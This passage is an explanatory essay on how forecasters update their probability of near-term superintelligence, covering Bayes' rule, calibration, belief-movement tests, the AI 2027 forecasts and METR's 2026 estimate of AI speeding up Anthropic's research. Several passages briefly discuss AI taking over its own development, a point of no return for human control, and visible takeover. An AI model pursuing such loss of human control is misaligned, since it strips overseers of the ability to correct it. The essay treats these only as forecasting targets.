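# How people revise their probability that superintelligence is near, and why the revisions stir strong feelings

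## What does it mean to hold a probability that superintelligence is near?

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, and people who follow AI disagree widely about when it will. Many state their view as a probability, such as a 20% chance by the end of 2028 or a 50% chance by 2035. They revise the figure in response to new models, measurements and arguments, usually by a little but occasionally by a lot. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved sharply towards earlier dates. Such revisions stir strong feelings because the forecasters expect to live through what they are forecasting, and many of them think it could go very badly.

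Much of the public argument goes back to *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and colleagues. It describes, in dated instalments, how AI might take over its own development and become superintelligent. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland has a top record in forecasting competitions. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts several times.

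### A number for something that has never happened

A personal probability, which philosophers call a credence, is how likely one person thinks an event is, as a number from 0 to 100%. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there are no past superintelligences to count. A firm bidding for a contract or a doctor facing an unusual mixture of symptoms also acts on some degree of confidence about a case without close precedent. Putting a number on that confidence adds no knowledge, but it makes the confidence definite enough for other people to check.

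One check on a person's probabilities is whether they fit together, which is called coherence. Superintelligence by the end of 2030 includes every case in which it arrives by the end of 2027, so the later date should never get a lower probability. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied this kind of requirement to betting. In their approach, giving an event a probability of 40% means treating 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Suppose someone gives 40% to "by the end of 2027" and only 30% to "by the end of 2030". A bookmaker sells them a 2027 ticket for 40 cents and buys a 2030 ticket from them for 30, leaving them down 10 cents. If superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, they collect a dollar and owe a dollar. If it arrives between 2028 and 2030, they collect nothing and owe a dollar. If it arrives later, no more money changes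 hands. They lose at least 10 cents in every case, and they could have worked this out before betting.

Real bets on whether superintelligence is near are awkward because the winnings may arrive when money is no longer useful. In a discussion of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but granted that the offer would not work for people who think doom or utopia is certain soon after AGI. The betting price is therefore mostly a way to define what the probability means, though a bet on an earlier milestone, after which money is still useful, avoids most of the problem.

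Coherence is also a weak test. Someone who says 2% and someone who says 95% can both pass it. To tell them apart, forecasters use scoring rules, which measure how well their forecasts do over time. The simplest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 30%. If she says 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says zero it is 0.30, and if she says 50% it is 0.25. Any answer other than 30% has a higher expected penalty, so she does best by saying what she thinks.

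A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, someone who gave that a 20% chance has not necessarily made a mistake. To judge them, we would need to know whether about a fifth of all the things they gave a 20% chance came true. Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so the evidence about a forecaster has to come from their other forecasts. Some of that evidence exists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several groups, and his own, with 18 months of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This helps check the scenario's speed, but doesn't show whether the things its authors call 50% likely happen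 half the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Some experts doubt that such numbers are estimates at all. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI "doom" at 10% to 20%, but has also said of people who offer such figures: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." He has a point about precision, since nobody could defend 17% against 19%. But his range is still informative. It is far from the 99.99% that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives, and a person who believed Hinton's figure would have reason to live and vote differently from one who believed Yampolskiy's. Expressing a gut feeling as a number also makes it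 possible to find out that it was badly calibrated, which a phrase like "quite possibly" is too vague to allow.

### Near to what?

A probability is always the probability of a particular event, and people who say "AGI by 2030" often have different events in mind. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work, but the definition varies between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the group's forecasting model, largely replaces the term with narrower milestones.

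Two of these milestones matter most for what follows. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. SAR covers only AI research, but it is important because an AI that can do all AI research can help build the systems that do everything else. Superintelligence comes later and requires an AI to be "much better than the best humans", which the AI Futures Project defines as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

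Forecasts can depend heavily on the choice of milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The 69-year gap is hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks, and it is not obvious why automating the last occupations would take two more generations once machines beat people at every task. Much of the gap probably comes from wording, and the AI Futures Project cites the same survey for its very large framing effects. A reader who saw only one of the two dates would be misled about what the field expects.

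Two people can also give different dates even though they share the same forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* contains one person's estimate of the time between AGI and a strong form of superintelligence, an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it had its own labs and factories. The estimate is a 25% chance of less than two years, 50% of less than ten and 75% of less than fifty. If two friends accept that estimate and both feel sure that AGI will arrive in 2030, they could still answer differently when asked when "it" is coming, because one thinks of AGI and says 2030 while the other thinks of the strong superintelligence and says 2040, the median date.

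The faster one expects AI to improve once it does its own research, the less the choice of milestone matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI or to superintelligence, so for him the dates are close together and an imprecise label matters little. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but sometimes the acceleration dies down until more computing power arrives. Anyone who takes the slower runs seriously needs to specify which milestone they mean.

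Loss of human control is another kind of event, because it depends on what people and AI systems do as well as on what the systems can do. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover and from everybody's death. The point of no return might pass without anyone noticing. "Doom" is an even looser term. Axios reports that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. People also usually give their probability of doom without a date, so a person can think superintelligence is very near and doom is unlikely, or the reverse.

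Clearer definitions do not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### A spread over years

A timeline is a person's spread of probability over the years in which the milestone might arrive. It describes their view better than a single year would. People usually quote one of three figures from it. The median is the date by which they think arrival is 50% likely. The mode is the year they think most likely. The cumulative probability by a date is the chance they give to arrival on or before it, as in "30% by the end of 2029".

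For AI, these summaries tend to differ, because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but might take a very long time. In December 2025, for example, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate an AI project's coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. When a forecast has such a long late tail, the most likely year generally comes well before the median.

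Two forecasts can have the same median and still differ greatly. In an invented example, Ada and Ben both have a median at the end of 2031. Ada spreads her probability evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036. Ben thinks that either the present methods are about to succeed or something important is missing, so he puts 40% on 2027, 10% on the next four years combined and 50% on everything later.

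| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in 2027 | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of arrival in 2028 to 2031 | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of arrival after 2031 | 50% | 50% |
| Median | end of 2031 | end of 2031 |
| Mode | none: ten equal years | 2027 |

They give the same median, but Ben thinks the milestone is four times as likely to arrive before 2028. They should therefore feel quite differently about putting off something important until then.

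Their medians also respond differently to news. Suppose a striking result persuades each of them to take ten percentage points from the years after 2031 and put them on 2027. Ada's median is now the end of 2030, one year earlier than before. Ben's is the end of 2027, four years earlier. Both have shifted the same amount of probability, but a headline about medians would make Ben look much more excitable. How far a median moves is a bad measure of how much someone has changed their mind, unless you also know how their probability is spread across the years.

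Many published timelines are also conditional. When Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz likewise notes that timelines lengthen if companies or governments agree to limit the pace. Such a condition can change the probability considerably. If someone thinks SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, their overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. With the same view of the technology, they consider SAR by that date likely if nobody slows down, but slightly less likely than not overall. Because their forecast assumes no slowdown, Lifland and colleagues can consistently predict SAR in 2027 and call for a pause in the same post.

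### The stories of January 2026

Confusion between modes and medians spread to the wider public in January 2026. *AI 2027* got its title because 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when writing began. Lifland recalled in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that this median had moved somewhat later by publication, but that the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. It was therefore close to their mode. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario saying so, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

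At the end of December the AI Futures Project released its new model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of catastrophe. The Guardian's story, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that he had "rolled back his timeline". It put AI that codes on its own in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The story did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but a reader would still have thought the forecast had moved back several years.

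The AI Futures Project replied later that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, explaining that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with a date from the new model. That date was the model's output with every input set to its median, which can differ noticeably from the median over many simulated runs. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode directly with Kokotajlo's new medians. The model's website showed Lifland's inputs by default, and the papers treated the result as Kokotajlo's view, although Lifland's timelines were longer.

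A reporter who noted Ben's mode (2027) in spring and his median (2031) in winter could write that he had pushed back his forecast for superintelligence by four years, even though he had not changed his mind.

The AI 2027 authors had changed their forecasts, but by less than the stories implied. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a bare year stands for its midpoint, as in their graph, those are delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. They accepted some of the blame for the stories because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Their comparison is also a little rough, because the statement they cite for Kokotajlo's April 2025 median concerns "the intelligence explosion", which is close to TED-AI but not quite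 the same milestone.

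## How far should new evidence move the number?

Whether Kokotajlo overreacted depends on what he learned between his two forecasts, and on how much more probable those discoveries were if AGI was far off than if it was close. Bayes' rule, which goes back to a 1763 essay by the English minister Thomas Bayes, uses this kind of comparison to update a probability. The size of Kokotajlo's delay is not enough to tell whether he overreacted.

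A third invented forecaster, Clara, thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2027. Then a leading AI company publishes a report that its models now do most of its research. Clara thinks such a report had a 75% chance of appearing by now if superintelligence is coming by the end of 2027, and an 18.75% chance if it isn't, since a company might automate much of its research and still be years away from superintelligence. By her estimates, the report is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

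The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Clara's 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

One quarter times 4 is 1, which means even odds, so Clara's new probability is 50%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 situations like Clara's, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 in 200, and the report appears in 150 of those. It also appears in 18.75% of the other 800, which is another 150. So the report appears in 300 cases, and superintelligence follows in half of them. In the 700 cases without a report, superintelligence follows in only 50. If the date for such a report had passed without one, Clara should have lowered her probability to about 7%.

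People who start from different probabilities should move by different amounts, even if they agree completely about what the report is worth.

| Before | If the report appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 24% |
| 80% | 94% | 55% |

Someone who goes from 1% to 4% has raised his odds fourfold, as Clara has, even though she may think he is ignoring the news. Their disagreement comes from what each believed before the report.

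In practice, the difficult input to estimate is the 18.75%, the chance that something like the report would appear even if superintelligence were ten years away. People can more easily picture the report as a step toward superintelligence. If the company would have given a spectacular demonstration in either case, the demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the number.

### Today's number and tomorrow's

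Before Clara knows whether the report will appear, she thinks there is a 30% chance that it will. Its appearance would raise her probability to 50%, and its absence would lower it to 7.14%. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 7.14%, or 20%, which is the probability she started with.

This happens with any evidence. If H is the hypothesis and E the evidence, then

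P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

because the right-hand side only splits the cases in which H is true into those with the evidence and those without it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the result that name. If Clara expected the news to leave her at 30% on average, she would already have reason to say 30% today.

Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. The courts counted a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches supposedly tried to seem virtuous. Someone reasons the same way if they take every powerful new model as a sign that superintelligence is near and every disappointing one as a sign that the companies are hiding their best work. If a powerful model should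 raise their probability that superintelligence is near, the lack of one has to lower it.

A sensible person's forecast can be more likely to fall than to rise, as long as the average of its possible future values, weighted by their probabilities, equals its current value. Clara's forecast has a 70% chance of falling and a 30% chance of rising, but a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise. A predictable direction is therefore not a mistake in itself, though Yudkowsky once wrote, in a Facebook post, of watching others update "in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that this is normal for questions of the form "will it happen by this date?". On most days nothing happens and the forecast falls slightly, and on a rare day it rises sharply.

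Lewis finds that updates can be lopsided in the same way without a deadline. In early 2022, a forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron more often than not. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, but if good news is twice as likely, the average of the possible new forecasts is still 60%. A long run of small rises is therefore poor evidence that someone was slow to see the obvious, which only a record of many forecasts could show.

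People who were ahead of the crowd need the same scrutiny. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is 90% and correctly calibrated, and a forecaster who says 99% to all of them. Nine of the events happen, so the consensus moves towards her nine times and she seems to have been ahead of it. Yet her Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the extra penalty for her one miss outweighs her small gains on the other nine questions.

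Conservation also limits how often large reversals should happen. Clara is at 20%, so her chance of ever reaching 80% can be at most a quarter, because a quarter of 80% is 20%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues by the same reasoning that people who give AI doom a 1% chance should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever be at 2%.

### When the source might be wrong

Companies have reasons to exaggerate, so suppose Clara thought beforehand that there was an even chance that a report of this kind would be uninformative, with an 18.75% chance of appearing whether or not superintelligence is near. If superintelligence is near, the chance of seeing the report is now the average of 75% and 18.75%, or about 47%. If it is not near, the chance is still 18.75%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.5, and her new probability is about 38% instead of 50%.

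That figure assumes that an unreliable company publishes fairly rarely. If it would publish such a report 75% of the time regardless of the facts, the ratio is only 1.6 and Clara should raise her probability only to about 29%. The answer also depends on when she judges the report's reliability. If she has read the report and still thinks it is as likely as not to be worthless, she should average 50% and her original 20%, which gives 35%.

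Doubt about a source's reliability limits how much its announcements should change a person's estimate. If a source has a 10% chance of announcing a breakthrough that hasn't happened, the likelihood ratio of its announcement can't exceed 10, however impressive the details. Someone who starts at 20% should therefore rise to at most 71%.

Repetition of the same evidence deserves little weight. A second report, from a company that reached the same result independently, would have its own likelihood ratio of 4 and would take Clara from 50% to 80%. Ten newspaper articles about the original report would add almost nothing, because newspapers were going to cover the report anyway once it was out.

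Clara should also consider how she came to hear of a report. Suppose four companies could each have published one, independently, with the same 75% and 18.75% chances. If she knows only that at least one of them did, the evidence is weak, because there was a 99.6% chance of that if superintelligence is near and a 56% chance if it isn't. Her probability should rise to only about 31%. If she knows that one company published and the other three had nothing to report, it should fall to about 3%. People mostly hear about the company that published, so they can easily forget to count the others.

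### What a quiet year does

A year without superintelligence is also evidence about timelines. Ada spread her probability evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036, so her median was the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, she has to remove that year and divide its 10% equally among the other nine, which raises each to about 11%. Her median then moves six months later, to the middle of 2032.

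Ada has made no mistake and changed none of her views about the technology. At the start of 2027 her median was five years away. A year later it is four and a half years away, so the date has moved six months later even though the wait is shorter. Five quiet years in a row would move her median to mid-2034, and someone comparing her old and new dates could accuse her of putting off the event by two and a half years. Ben, who had 40% on 2027 alone, has to revise his forecast much more. After the same quiet year he should think it 83% likely that superintelligence will come after 2031, up from 50%.

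People find this kind of updating hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being somewhere in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. *Diminishing Hopes*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, explains why by adding two imaginary drawers that stand for "somewhere else". The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, and after four turn out to be empty, six remain, four of them in the desk.

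Each of the 61 students answered two questions, one about the long-run chance and one about the next step. One question involved the desk and the other a bus stop late at night. Only 12 students said that the long-run chance falls and the next-step chance rises, and none got all the numbers right. Many treated the 80% as a fixed property of the desk that searching could not change. When the researchers drew the two extra drawers and described them as locked, 18 of 54 new participants solved the problem, but none of them could apply the method to the bus stop.

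For AI, the equivalent of the empty drawer is another year without the milestone. After such a year, Ada's estimate of the chance that it arrives in the next twelve months rises from 10% to 11%, while her estimate for arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 50% to 44%. She could reasonably feel more nervous about the coming year and less convinced that it will happen soon.

Ada's wait gets shorter because she is sure that superintelligence will come by 2036. Someone who instead gives it a constant 10% chance each year has a median arrival date about six and a half years ahead, and the median will still be that far ahead after any number of years without superintelligence. A forecast that always puts AI the same distance away, as in the old joke, is therefore consistent, provided the person has some reason to think that the yearly chance stays the same.

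Usually nobody knows the yearly chance of success, so the years without success are also evidence about what that chance is. In 2021 Tom Davidson wrote a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that asked what somebody should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since heard only how much effort was going into it and that AGI did not exist yet. As Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains, his method starts with a chance of success in the first year and lowers it as failures accumulate. In a simple version, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 150 after fifty failures. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which comes from a subjective choice of comparisons with other technologies. It also depends heavily on the date from which one starts counting, because years in which nobody could have succeeded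 provide little evidence.

Many years without AI arriving are much stronger evidence against a high yearly chance of arrival than against a low one. In a 2012 essay quoted in the online edition of Falk and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon pointed out that if AI had had a 10% chance of arriving each year since 1956, the chance of it not arriving within 56 years would have been only 0.3%. With a yearly chance of 1%, such a wait would have been more likely than not. This reasoning can provide a starting estimate, but anyone who has looked at what AI systems can do now has far better evidence.

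Most years without superintelligence also bring other evidence about how soon it will arrive. Even faster progress can rationally lengthen a person's timeline, if they had allowed for progress that was faster still. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025) explains why his timeline had become longer, although he thought progress that year had probably been somewhat faster than before. The length of the software tasks that AI could complete half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR, was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. But he had also taken seriously the possibility of much faster progress, which might already have brought AI to tasks that take people eight hours, and that had not happened.

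### Do people move too much?

All this applies to a person who knows how strong their evidence is. An outsider who sees only the forecasts usually can't check the likelihood ratios behind them. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that doesn't require those ratios.

It compares movement with uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is zero when a person is sure either way and highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. At 20%, Clara's uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so, roughly, people should change their minds only as much as they are learning.

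To prove this, suppose a forecast goes from p to q. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, so p − q is zero on average, and so is the product.

In Clara's example, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the report appears, her probability moves by 0.3, or 0.09 when squared. If it doesn't, her probability moves by about 0.13, or 0.017 when squared. Weighting these squares by the chance of each outcome gives an expected movement of 0.039. Her uncertainty starts at 0.16 and will rise to 0.25 with the report or fall to 0.066 without it. The weighted average is 0.121, which is 0.039 below where she started.

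By the end of 2027 she will know the answer and have no uncertainty left, so she should expect a total movement of 0.16 over the whole period. If she stops before the answer is known, she should expect less. The single jump to 50% accounts for 0.09, more than half of the 0.16.

The 0.16 is an average across the possible outcomes, so her total movement can exceed it. At 50% she is more uncertain than before and should expect another 0.25 of movement before the end of the year, for a total of 0.34. But she was more likely to land at 7%, where the expected total is only 0.08. Weighted by their likelihood, the two totals average 0.16. One large jump therefore doesn't show whether someone overreacts.

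Even a long series of swings by one person is weak evidence that they are updating incorrectly. By Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a forecaster who starts from 20% and updates correctly has at most a 5% chance that the squared changes in their forecast will add up to more than about 2.2. Reaching that total would take about 24 swings between 20% and 50%. Too little movement is even harder to detect in a single record, since a forecaster might have good reasons to move from 50% to certainty in tiny steps.

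Because the test squares each change, large moves should be much rarer than small ones. Clara's 0.16 corresponds to 1,600 moves of one percentage point, 16 moves of ten points, or fewer than two of thirty. The online post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers whether people who follow AI should therefore expect to shift by a point every few days. A commenter objects that the answer depends on how the evidence arrives. If someone's 50% chance of doom is spread evenly over the next ten years and there are no warning signs, their forecast will fall by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and make a large move only if doom arrives.

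The test is most useful when applied to many forecasts at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to about 593,000 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made on 291 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. Overall, the estimates moved 20% more than the volunteers' gains in certainty justified. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this. The tendency to move too much also seemed to be a personal trait. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second. The volunteers were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

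Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to the ideal. They moved about 5% too much during sports matches, and about 1% too much once the researchers left out very small trades. A computer program's forecasts of baseball games moved about 7% too little. These data include no forecasts about AI, and sports bettors get feedback within hours, unlike AI forecasters.

Some of the excess probably comes from treating weak evidence as if it were stronger. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI news daily gets mostly weak signals. Ten independent items with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each should take Clara from 20% to 39%. If she treats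 each as 1.3, which hardly feels like an exaggeration, she arrives at 78%. The same finding suggests that she may move too little when a decisive result arrives.

Giving earlier beliefs too little weight has a similar effect. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model people who do this and find that their views follow the latest news and never settle. New evidence for a belief can even make them less confident in it, if that evidence is weaker than the earlier evidence they now underweight. Experiments in *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) found that participants underreacted to signals when judging what was currently true, but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting what would happen. If this carries over to AI, people may be too slow to accept that a lab has automated its research, yet move their date for superintelligence too far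 because of it. This is only a guess, since none of the participants were making forecasts like that.

A person can pass the movement test by updating correctly within a mistaken picture of the world. The test also works only on probabilities of a definite event. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a forecaster announces only an expected year, no sequence of announcements, however wild, is suspicious unless one also knows how widely the forecaster's probability was spread across possible years.

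### What Bayes' rule leaves open

Clara could calculate her 50% because she was working with a known set of possibilities. A colleague then mentions that the company is about to sell shares and might publish such a report to impress investors, which she had not considered. She now thinks the report had a 37.5% chance of appearing even if superintelligence is not near, so the likelihood ratio drops to 2 and her probability to 33%. She revised her estimate because of a new hypothesis, not a new event, and Bayes' rule does not determine how much probability to give that hypothesis. She also could not have allowed for it in advance by averaging over her possible future views, as she did with the report.

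Old evidence is also a problem for Bayesian updating. Since 1859 astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right amount, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that a strict Bayesian can't count the shift as support. It was already certain, so its probability was 100% whether or not the theory was true, and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the theory's probability unchanged. Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein had learned something new, namely that the theory *implied* the shift. People have to work out such implications, which an ideal reasoner would have seen from the start.

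AI forecasters often change their minds without new evidence, by noticing what a familiar trend implies or by finding a mistake in a spreadsheet. A commenter on the online essay *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* wants to separate this re-weighing of existing evidence from updates on new evidence, because it is unclear what conservation of expected evidence means when nobody has defined the evidence. That seems right as a warning against applying the formula mechanically, but the changes are still legitimate, since a person who finds an error in their reasoning should not keep the old number.

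Arguments can also lack an obvious likelihood. An essay might persuade Clara that superintelligence is at least as likely to arrive in 2029 as in 2028, although she never had a view on how likely she was to read such an essay. Zhao (2022), in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, proposes rules for learning from such comparisons. One requirement is that the order of the comparisons should make no difference, as long as they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. The rules extend Bayesian methods to some useful cases, but Clara still has to decide whether the essay is right.

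The most serious problem arises when the whole model is wrong. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model, an influential attempt to forecast when AGI will arrive, estimated how much computation it would take to train one, partly by comparison with the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how she then estimated when the available computation, adjusted for better algorithms, would reach that amount. In a model like this, an error in the growth rate affects every date. If the remaining gap is ten doublings, it takes ten years to close at one doubling a year and five years at two. The economics paper *Divisible Updating* notes that Bayesian beliefs are sure to converge on the truth in correctly specified models, which in effect means that the truth must be among the possibilities considered at the start. More data can't correct a forecast that gave the true growth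 rate zero probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

Forecasters usually allow for the possibility that their model is wrong by giving some probability to another. Suppose a forecaster's favourite model gives a 2% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027. She reserves 10% of her probability for a rival model with faster growth, which gives a 20% chance, so her overall figure is 3.8%. She then sees a new measurement that had a 1% chance under her favourite model and a 50% chance under the rival. The likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of the rival should make her 85% confident in it and raise her figure for 2027 to about 17%. A smaller increase would be a mistake, even though a single measurement has more than quadrupled her figure.

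## What made so many forecasters change their numbers in November 2026?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project was in much the same position as this forecaster. A new estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was far higher than the group's model had led them to expect, and within five days they had moved their forecasts earlier by a year or more. Several other well-known forecasters also announced earlier dates in the same two weeks.

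The estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks had previously come from the AI companies themselves. This time Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had invited outsiders to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

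### What METR measured

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was a speedup of around 2 times on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

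The result depends a good deal on analytical choices. METR's alternatives gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The apparent pace of progress also depends on whether one counts models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at the model Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.) He thinks the single-jump account no longer holds once the unreleased models are included.

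A single jump might have had a cause that won't repeat. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, considers whether the model was larger than the trend would suggest, in which case progress could slow down again. It also considers whether Anthropic tunes its models heavily to its internal benchmarks, which is the opposite of METR's second explanation. On the question of size, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

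For a forecast, the cause of the speedup matters more than its exact size. If AI made Anthropic faster, better AI should speed it up again, whereas a speedup from hiring more people would give no particular reason to expect further acceleration. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the first pick-up in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

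Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The missing material covers algorithmic progress, bottlenecks, forecasts of future models and, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI. Cotra, who built the Bio Anchors model, now works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the full version.

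An outsider therefore has a measurement with a wide range and the opinion of some well-informed people. That opinion deserves weight because METR saw far more than it could publish, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### From a speedup to a date

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecasts on 10 November. They first estimated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure of 1.9 gives roughly the same result (1 + 0.72 = 1.72).

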